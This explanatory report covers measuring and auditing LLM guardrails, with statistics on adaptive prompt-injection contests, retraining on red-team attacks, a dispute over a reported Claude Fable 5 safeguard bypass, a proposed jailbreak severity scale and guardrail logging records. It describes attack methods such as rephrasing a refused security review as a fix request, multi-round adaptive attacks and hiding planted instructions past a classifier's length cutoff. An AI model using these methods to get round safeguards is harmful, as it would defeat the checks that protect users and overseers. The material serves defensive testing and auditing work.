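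Testers found no universal jailbreaks of the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system in 198,000 queries, which gives an upper limit of about 15 per million queries. They spent 1,736 hours on the attempt, and finding none in that time is consistent with a rate of one every 580 hours or so. Ten people working full-time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half.

Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older pair. At that rate, they would find an average of 1.1 in 198,000 queries, and none about 32% of the time. Finding none in 198,000 queries against the final system is therefore weak evidence that it is better than the design it replaced. A longer campaign that found none would have been much stronger evidence.

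### One attempt and a thousand

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in ten attempts and 63% in a thousand, as in the earlier example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. An operator should therefore calculate the chance over all the attempts it expects before deciding that a per-attempt rate is low enough. The formula can overestimate or underestimate that chance when attempts are not independent.

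Extrapolating from the single-attempt success rate as if attempts were independent exaggerates the danger when some targets are easy and others are nearly impossible. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt. If attempts were independent, that rate would rise to 38% after ten and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably succeeded early in the easy scenarios, so most later attempts were on the hard ones.

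The formula understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested this with a 21-scenario benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. An attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones.

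| Defending model | Attacks succeeding in round 1 | Attacks succeeding by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. To check whether attackers were learning from earlier attempts or just benefiting from more tries, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios in which some attackers could not see their previous attempts. Attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none of 36, although both groups had 15 attempts per contest.

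Attackers also did better when the defender had no memory of earlier attempts. Across three scenarios, they won 31 of 54 contests when it lacked that memory and 17 of 54 when it had it. A red team should therefore test with the same memory settings as the real product. If customers can start a new chat after every refusal, a test in one continuous conversation may make the assistant look safer than it is.

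Average rates can also hide large differences between tasks. In one scenario, where the defender had to protect a secret, an Opus attacker beat the Opus defender in 38 of 60 contests and the Gemini defender in 12 of 60. In another, where the defender had to resist a forged claim of authority, the same attacker beat Gemini in 47 of 60 contests and never beat Opus. A business that chose a model by its overall score could therefore pick the worse one for its task.

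The benchmark ran only five contests for most combinations of models and scenarios and gave the defenders no real tools, and the attacking models may have refused to try some attacks. Scoring also affects the results. The conference abstract gives final rates of 8.3–19.0%, slightly higher than those in the later version of the paper, but the effect of extra rounds is far larger than that difference.

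### Why fixed attack sets mislead

The easiest way to test a guardrail is to run a published collection of old attacks against it. Other testers can readily repeat the results, and a high failure rate always shows a problem. A low rate is much less informative, because the developer may have trained the guardrail on the same or very similar attacks, and real attackers will drop any attack that no longer works.

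Old attacks may also work less well on models other than the one they were developed against. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed each sequence three times against each of the three models. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the original model but in only 12% on the other two. A set of attacks developed against one model could therefore make another model look far safer, even if it has just as many weaknesses of its own.

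Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than stock ones, as Nasr and colleagues showed against 12 published defences in work that later appeared at the USENIX Security conference. For example, Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark's stock attacks, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. Against MELON, the defence that runs each task twice, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about MELON's design and 95% of the time with full details of it.

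Adaptive tests vary in strength too. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used adaptive searches against an 8-billion-parameter model with Meta SecAlign's training. The stronger search succeeded on 5 of 40 tasks, but on only 7 of the 40 when the model had no such defence. A small model wrote the attacks, and the agent under attack may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Operators should therefore always ask how the same attack did against an unprotected system. If it usually failed there too, the test provides little evidence about the defence.

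Fixed sets of attacks are still a quick way to check that an update hasn't brought back an old vulnerability. The shop could rerun every attack that had ever worked against its assistant whenever it changed the model or a threshold. It would still need testers to look for new attacks.

### Repairing what testers find

After a campaign, the developer has to decide how broad a repair to make. Blocking one specific attack is quick, but testers may soon find a variation. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that used encoded conversations to avoid detection, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. AISI's tests of OpenAI's system led to repairs that included further classifier training and fixes to product settings that had let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

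Developers also retrain models on the attacks that a red team collects. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a better-defended model. They used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

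The researchers then trained separate copies of each model on each tool's attacks. They used supervised training, in which the model learns to copy recorded correct actions, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested every trained model on 40 different tasks with three kinds of attack not used in its training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

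| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |

PISmith found more attacks on both models but produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Only the first difference, 19 tasks against 11, is large. The others are one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Even a gap as large as the first would occur about one time in ten between two equally good defences, if the two sets of results were independent. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often these agents would fail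 in ordinary use. The results undermine the assumption that a larger collection of attacks must give a better defence, but they are far from showing that it usually gives a worse one.

He et al. think the problem is a loss of variety, known as mode collapse. An automated attacker is rewarded for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, it can get more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these mostly reward differences in wording, so the attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. The defender then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking the same question of vendors who say they tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks.

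To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the collected attacks by strategy and measured how well those strategies accounted for a separate set of attacks. Coverage stopped improving early for both tools, although they kept finding successful attacks. The researchers then built a tool that gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy it hasn't used before. It found attacks on more of the practice tasks than either of the other tools, and its attacks produced the best defence in all four set-ups, with between 1 and 8 of the 40 tasks hijacked. Finding many attacks therefore does no harm if they are different enough.

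This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A language model judged whether one strategy accounted for another, and nobody has checked its judgements against people's. The tools also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled them. He and colleagues acknowledge that poor coverage may not be the only cause.

Retraining can also damage an agent's ordinary work. Llama-8B completed about 40% of the benchmark's harmless tasks before training, but about 15% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. That agent had one of the lower hijacking rates in the table, but an agent that abandons most of its work gives attackers fewer chances to misuse it. The full PIPETTE method, which also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, avoided this loss on both small models. Adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task still hijacked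 up to 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way, and a stronger attacking model might do better.

He and colleagues attacked each original model, trained it on the results and did not repeat the cycle. They acknowledge that one pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the training. A developer checking a repair should therefore rerun the old attacks to see whether the repair worked, then tell testers everything that has changed and give them time to attack the repaired system.

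## The Fable 5 suspension and the grading of reported bypasses

When a company's own red team finds a jailbreak, the company decides how serious it is and what to repair. In June 2026, a finding about Claude Fable 5 reached the US government within days of the model's release. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was and had no agreed scale to settle the question. The model was offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

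### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had also approved the release.

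Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding, and the NSA replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed.

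Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use them inside or outside the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

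That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

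### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They asked the models to fix the code instead, and turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

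Other accounts make the output sound more dangerous. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said these were mainly about Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept". Anthropic says the model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. All three accounts could be describing the same scripts. To check that a repair works, a programmer has to try to trigger the flaw, and a script that does this also shows that the flaw is exploitable on any machine without the repair. Such a script is still far from a finished attack, which would have to do something useful to the attacker after triggering the flaw.

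Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had bypassed the classifiers only within their safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless.

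Moussouris went further and denied that this was a bypass. In her view, the researchers' requests worked because they were for the routine work of defenders, who find flaws, fix them and test the fixes.

Administration officials described a much more serious bypass, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic told officials other available models could easily do the same things, but that the officials still maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

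Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what the researchers obtained, but it is weaker evidence of how much their technique could obtain. The code contained known or planted flaws that seem to have been fairly simple, so even an unrestricted Mythos 5 could not have shown much of its advantage. A better test would have applied the same technique to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 had found those too, the officials would have been largely right, however ordinary the requests looked. Anthropic's published account doesn't describe such a test. The government hasn't published the NSA's review or any findings from the other five companies. On 12 June, Anthropic believed that officials had received only one potential jailbreak.

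Anthropic and Moussouris have the stronger case on the public evidence, because they describe specific tasks and results, while the officials' claim rests on anonymous statements to journalists.

### The government's reasons

The government did not publish its order or the reasons for it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time. But Reuters saw a copy of the 12 June letter, in which Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

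The letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation covers goods and software that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence some factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

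Lutnick explained a little more about what had changed in later letters. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, and cited "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. DW reported that, in the letter lifting the controls, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

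The passages that journalists have quoted deal with who might use the models and how Anthropic would behave. They don't include a test result or an assessment of how serious the bypass was.

Anthropic's behaviour may have mattered a great deal to the decision. "Export controls were a last resort", a senior White House official told Politico, in a comment quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The official said the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details on the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

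If officials believed that Anthropic was refusing to fix a dangerous flaw, their reaction is easier to understand, even if the flaw was actually minor. But the controls would then be poor evidence of how serious the bypass was.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for missing evidence that would settle most of this dispute if provided in full. In a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

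### The repair and its price

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker.

This figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how the classifier would do against an adaptive attack.

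Fable 5 sends the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier therefore hardly hinders an attacker. It also gives programmers more false positives. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that no one could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The repair may still have been worth making, more for political reasons than for security, since it probably helped to end the suspension.

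Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. But the judgement is public only through Anthropic's account, which gives no failure rate or description of the tests. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

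### Other claims to have broken Fable 5

There was evidence before the Amazon finding that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, which reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considered AISI's technique too limited to count as one. It had also said at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials in Washington should therefore not have been surprised that a bypass existed, and they needed a way to judge how serious a particular one was.

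Members of the public also claimed jailbreaks. The best-known claim came from a popular jailbreaker who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, and Resilient Cyber calls it an "alleged jailbreak". Anthropic answered such reports as a group, saying on 12 June that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either entirely benign responses or minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos. On 30 June it classed all the reports so far as minor and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit new reports.

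Neither statement discusses Pliny's claim individually, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic reproduced it, blocked it or dismissed it. Some public claims also involve things Anthropic doesn't try to prevent. For example, the company publishes its system prompts and doesn't count getting Claude to reveal one as a cybersecurity risk.

The best outside evidence came at the end of July. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the *State of Jailbreaks* talk, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so the comparison is much fairer than one based on a collection of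 screenshots. The result counts against the claim that Fable 5 was easy to break, although a test with a larger budget or different attackers could still have found a way in.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

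A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up | Widely available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
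| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to get from the technique to an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The first axis, capability gain, concerns skill in hacking, and the third, ease of weaponization, concerns skill in handling language models. A jailbreak that anyone could operate might therefore give a professional hacker nothing new. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists twenty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the two, so the capability gain is lower.

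The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection demonstration like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

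Graders can use their judgement to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer can't block the technique quickly, or if the technique becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

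Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### The same flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021.

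Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of machines that nobody knew to protect. If the technique worked only on that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total. But a grader may raise the level for output such as an unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software.

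If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same code, the finding is CJS-0. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops. The model's behavior and the safeguard's failure are the same in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have changed.

This seems right as a measure of danger, but a grade is only valid for a particular date and list of alternatives, so anyone who relies on it later needs to know both. Grades can also go up, because a technique that gets nothing new out of one model might get a great deal out of its successor, if it still works.

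The grade for the Amazon finding depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do everything in the report, which would make it CJS-0. If the officials were right that the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, it would have scored near the top for capability gain and probably high for breadth. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed somebody to run the tests.

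Graders also have to decide what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic includes other AI models, and the ones it used in its comparison could do the work without a bypass. It is less clear how to treat a rival model that does the same work only after a jailbreak costing $300. Counting it would be realistic, since attackers can go to the weakest product. But each poorly guarded model would then lower the grade of jailbreaks on all the others, and developers would have less reason to fix those jailbreaks.

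### Criticism and rival proposals

The most obvious objection is that a developer helps to grade its own failures. A Resilient Cyber post compares this to software vendors keeping their own system for scoring vulnerabilities, and would prefer that an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintain the scale. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The post's writer is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased, but the objection doesn't depend on OWASP being the right body to maintain the scale.

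The rule against lowering a score offers some protection, since a developer can't rate a jailbreak critical and then lower it to medium. But the rule applies only after the developer has scored the four axes, and scoring the first, capability gain, involves a lot of judgement. A developer can score the gain as zero without breaking any rule if it compares its jailbroken model with a generous list of alternatives or tests it on easy code.

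People who report jailbreaks already complain about this kind of power. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave has unusually good access as the head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release.

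The discoverability axis might worsen relations between researchers and companies. A finding gets a lower score if its reporter keeps it secret and a full score if it is public. This reasonably describes risk, but a researcher who thinks a company is ignoring a serious jailbreak could raise the jailbreak's grade by publishing it.

Resilient Cyber's other criticism is that the CJS scale grades a technique without considering where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Businesses would have to adjust the grade for their own circumstances, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers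 could reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules with a method that considers more of the circumstances.

CNAS had published a rival proposal on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its own. Three of its four axes resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth. Such an axis would have been useful for grading AISI's finding, which became more serious when it extended from single exchanges to agents.

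The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to take in reports, reproduce each attack, try it on models from across the industry and assess the risk. This would largely solve the problem of self-grading, and it would have produced the comparison that both sides lacked on 12 June. It would also give much more influence to a government that had just withdrawn a product without publishing its evidence, so it would work best if the agencies had to publish their grades and reasons.

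By November an industry group had taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system closely resembles Anthropic's draft and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale makes it harder for one company to choose flattering definitions, and rivals have some reason to check each other's grades, but the scale still belongs to the companies whose models it grades.

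### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, Anthropic had argued that recalling a model over one narrow potential jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases if it became the industry-wide standard. These positions are compatible, because a company can reject that standard and still decide that its filters aren't good enough for its next model. But the pause makes it harder to treat CAISI's praise in June as a lasting verdict, because safeguards strong enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic will also decide when the filters have improved enough to end it.

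## What a record must contain to show that a guardrail was active

Red-team results and severity grades describe what a guardrail can stop, but after an incident an auditor needs to know whether it did anything in a particular conversation. Companies usually answer that their safeguards were active. Nobody can check that answer as it stands, because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

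### Six claims in one sentence

Suppose the online shop has added a classifier that scans attachments for planted instructions, but a £180 refund for a broken vase still goes to a stranger. If the shop says the classifier was active, it is making six claims.

| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The guardrail was deployed on this route | The classifier covers email, but nobody added it to the new chat window |
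| This version and configuration were in force | An engineer had raised the threshold that morning |
| It received this content | It read only the first few pages of a long form |
| It returned this verdict | It timed out, and the software filled in "allow" |
| The verdict was enforced | The classifier was on trial, and its verdicts had no effect |
| The response delivered is the one that was checked | The assistant rewrote its reply after the check |

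A route is the path a request takes through the software, from the channel it arrives on to the model that answers it. A business can have more routes than it realises. For example, the shop's software might switch to another company's model whenever its usual supplier has an outage. If the shop rents its classifier as part of the usual supplier's service, requests sent to the other model bypass the classifier. A red team would miss this if it tested only while the usual supplier was working.

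The server that runs a guardrail check has to record which version of the guardrail it used. The version's release date isn't enough to establish this, because engineers often update servers a few at a time. For an hour or two, the version that checks a request may depend on which server the request reaches.

The classifier and the model can also receive different text. Many classifiers accept only a limited length, so the software cuts off the rest. A seller could put the planted paragraph on page nine, past the cutoff, so that it reaches the model but not the classifier. The record has to identify the text each received.

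Enforcement can fail even when the verdict is right. An implementation error in Sharma and colleagues' system let through up to 128 tokens after a flag, but the logged verdicts would still have been correct. Enforcement can also be left off deliberately, as in the month-long shadow deployment of Constitutional Classifiers++, when the new system's flags blocked nothing. An auditor who had only the verdicts from that month could easily conclude that the new system had blocked what it flagged.

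### A record of one blocked request

The next table shows an invented guardrail record for a blocked request. A customer emailed the shop and attached the vase seller's returns form. The classifier flagged the form, so the software withheld it and gave the customer's email to a smaller model that has no access to the refund tool.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Places the check before or after a payment or a change of settings |
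| Request identifier | req-48213 | Links the check to the email, the reply and any refund |
| Route and checkpoint | Email, attachment text | Shows where the check took place |
| Guardrail version | Injection classifier 3.2, settings 117 | Identifies the exact classifier and configuration |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Shows how strict the classifier was at that moment |
| Score | 0.93 | Shows how suspicious it found the text |
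| Verdict | Block | The classifier's decision |
| Action | Attachment withheld, fallback used | What the software did about the decision |
| Error state | None | Shows whether the check finished properly |
| Model requested | Assistant-large | The model that would normally have replied |
| Model that answered | Assistant-small | The model that did reply |
| Hash of the text checked | 9f2c… | Identifies what the classifier received |
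| Hash of the text given to the model | 6b07… | Identifies what the model received |
| Hash of the reply checked | 41ab… | Identifies the reply that passed the output check |
| Hash of the reply sent | 41ab… | Identifies what the customer received |

The threshold and score are useful only together. Suppose a harmful input scores 0.78 and gets through. If the threshold is normally 0.80, the classifier narrowly missed the attack. If it is normally 0.70, someone had raised it, and the classifier would have caught the input at the normal setting.

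If a guardrail has several stages, the record needs a score from each stage that ran. In Constitutional Classifiers++, most exchanges never reached the larger classifier, so most records would correctly contain no score from it. The software should write "not escalated" in those records, because an empty field could also mean that the larger classifier had crashed.

The record needs separate fields for the verdict and the action, because different software produces them, and a third field for the error state. llmshieldr, a guardrail package for the R programming language, can use a language model as a reviewer, and its log counts the reviewer's errors. Its documentation advises treating a malformed reviewer answer as a safety signal. This is sensible because an attacker may be able to cause the error, for instance by sending a document so long that the check times out.

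A hash is a short string calculated from a text. Changing even one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. In the example, the two hashes for the reply match, so the customer received the reply that the shop had checked. The hash of the checked text differs from the hash of the text given to the model, as expected, because the software had removed the form. If an attachment had passed, the software would have hashed its text separately at both points, and different hashes would show that the classifier had read a shortened version.

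Software has to calculate each hash at the right moment. A hash of the uploaded file doesn't show what text the extraction tool found in it, including any white text on a white background. For a streamed answer, the last hash should cover only the words that reached the customer before the system stopped the stream.

The two model fields record which model was requested and which one replied. Fallback routing can make these different, and an investigator without both fields can blame the wrong model. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, every successful injection went through the fallback, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who had recorded only the requested model would have wrongly attributed them all to Fable 5.1. The fallback's reply also needs its own output check, recorded under the same request identifier, because the fallback route may have different guardrails or none.

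An accurate model name doesn't reveal every intervention. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave worse answers to some requests. An auditor could have found this in the action field, but not from the model name.

### Four failures that look alike

The stranger has the £180, and the customer knows only that no refund arrived. At least four different failures could have led to this.

| Failure | What the record contains | What needs repair |
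|---|---|---|
| No guardrail on the route | The request appears in the shop's general log but has no guardrail record | The route |
| Guardrail switched off or failing open | "Not run: disabled", or an error such as "timeout" followed by the action "allow" | The settings, or the rule for handling errors |
| Guardrail ran and missed | A score below the threshold, the verdict "allow" and no error | The classifier or its threshold |
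| Guardrail flagged without consequence | The verdict "block" and the action "allow" | The software that acts on verdicts |

A missing record is the hardest case to interpret. The route may have had no guardrail, or the guardrail may have been off. The record may also have been lost, or the software may have discarded it on purpose, since many businesses keep only a sample of their logs to save money. To narrow down the cause, the business needs a dated list of which guardrails belong on which route. It also helps if the software that calls the guardrail writes the record, because a classifier can't log anything after it crashes.

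Auditors can't reliably tell these failures apart by looking at the harmful result. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on a public set of toxic and harmless chats. The guardrail was running, but it caught only 54% of the unsafe examples.

Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that such a guardrail was off, and then learns that a harmful message got through. With the guardrail off, every harmful message gets through. With it on, 46% do. The chance that it was off is now:

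0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.46) ≈ 2%

If the guardrail normally missed only 1% of harmful messages, the same calculation would give about a 50% chance that it was running. So an auditor can learn very little from one bad result about whether a weak guardrail was running, and could not tell even with a very good one.

### Why passed checks belong in the log

To show that a guardrail was active, a record must include the checks that ended without a block as well as the blocks. A guardrail that runs but misses an attack produces no block, so an auditor with a log of blocks alone cannot tell whether the guardrail missed the attack or never examined it.

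Logging every check also reveals a broken guardrail much sooner. If the shop handles 2,000 emails a day and the classifier blocks 0.05% of them, it blocks one a day on average. If blocks occur independently, a working classifier will still block nothing on about 37% of days, and nothing over a three-day period about 5% of the time. If the shop records passes too, it expects 2,000 records a day, and someone can notice within minutes that they have stopped.

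The shop can then compare totals. If its general log has 2,000 emails and the classifier has 1,990 records, ten emails went unchecked or their records were lost, and the request identifiers show which ten. This works only if separate programs write the two logs. If one program writes both and fails, the totals will match even though both are wrong.

### Policies, test reports and refusals

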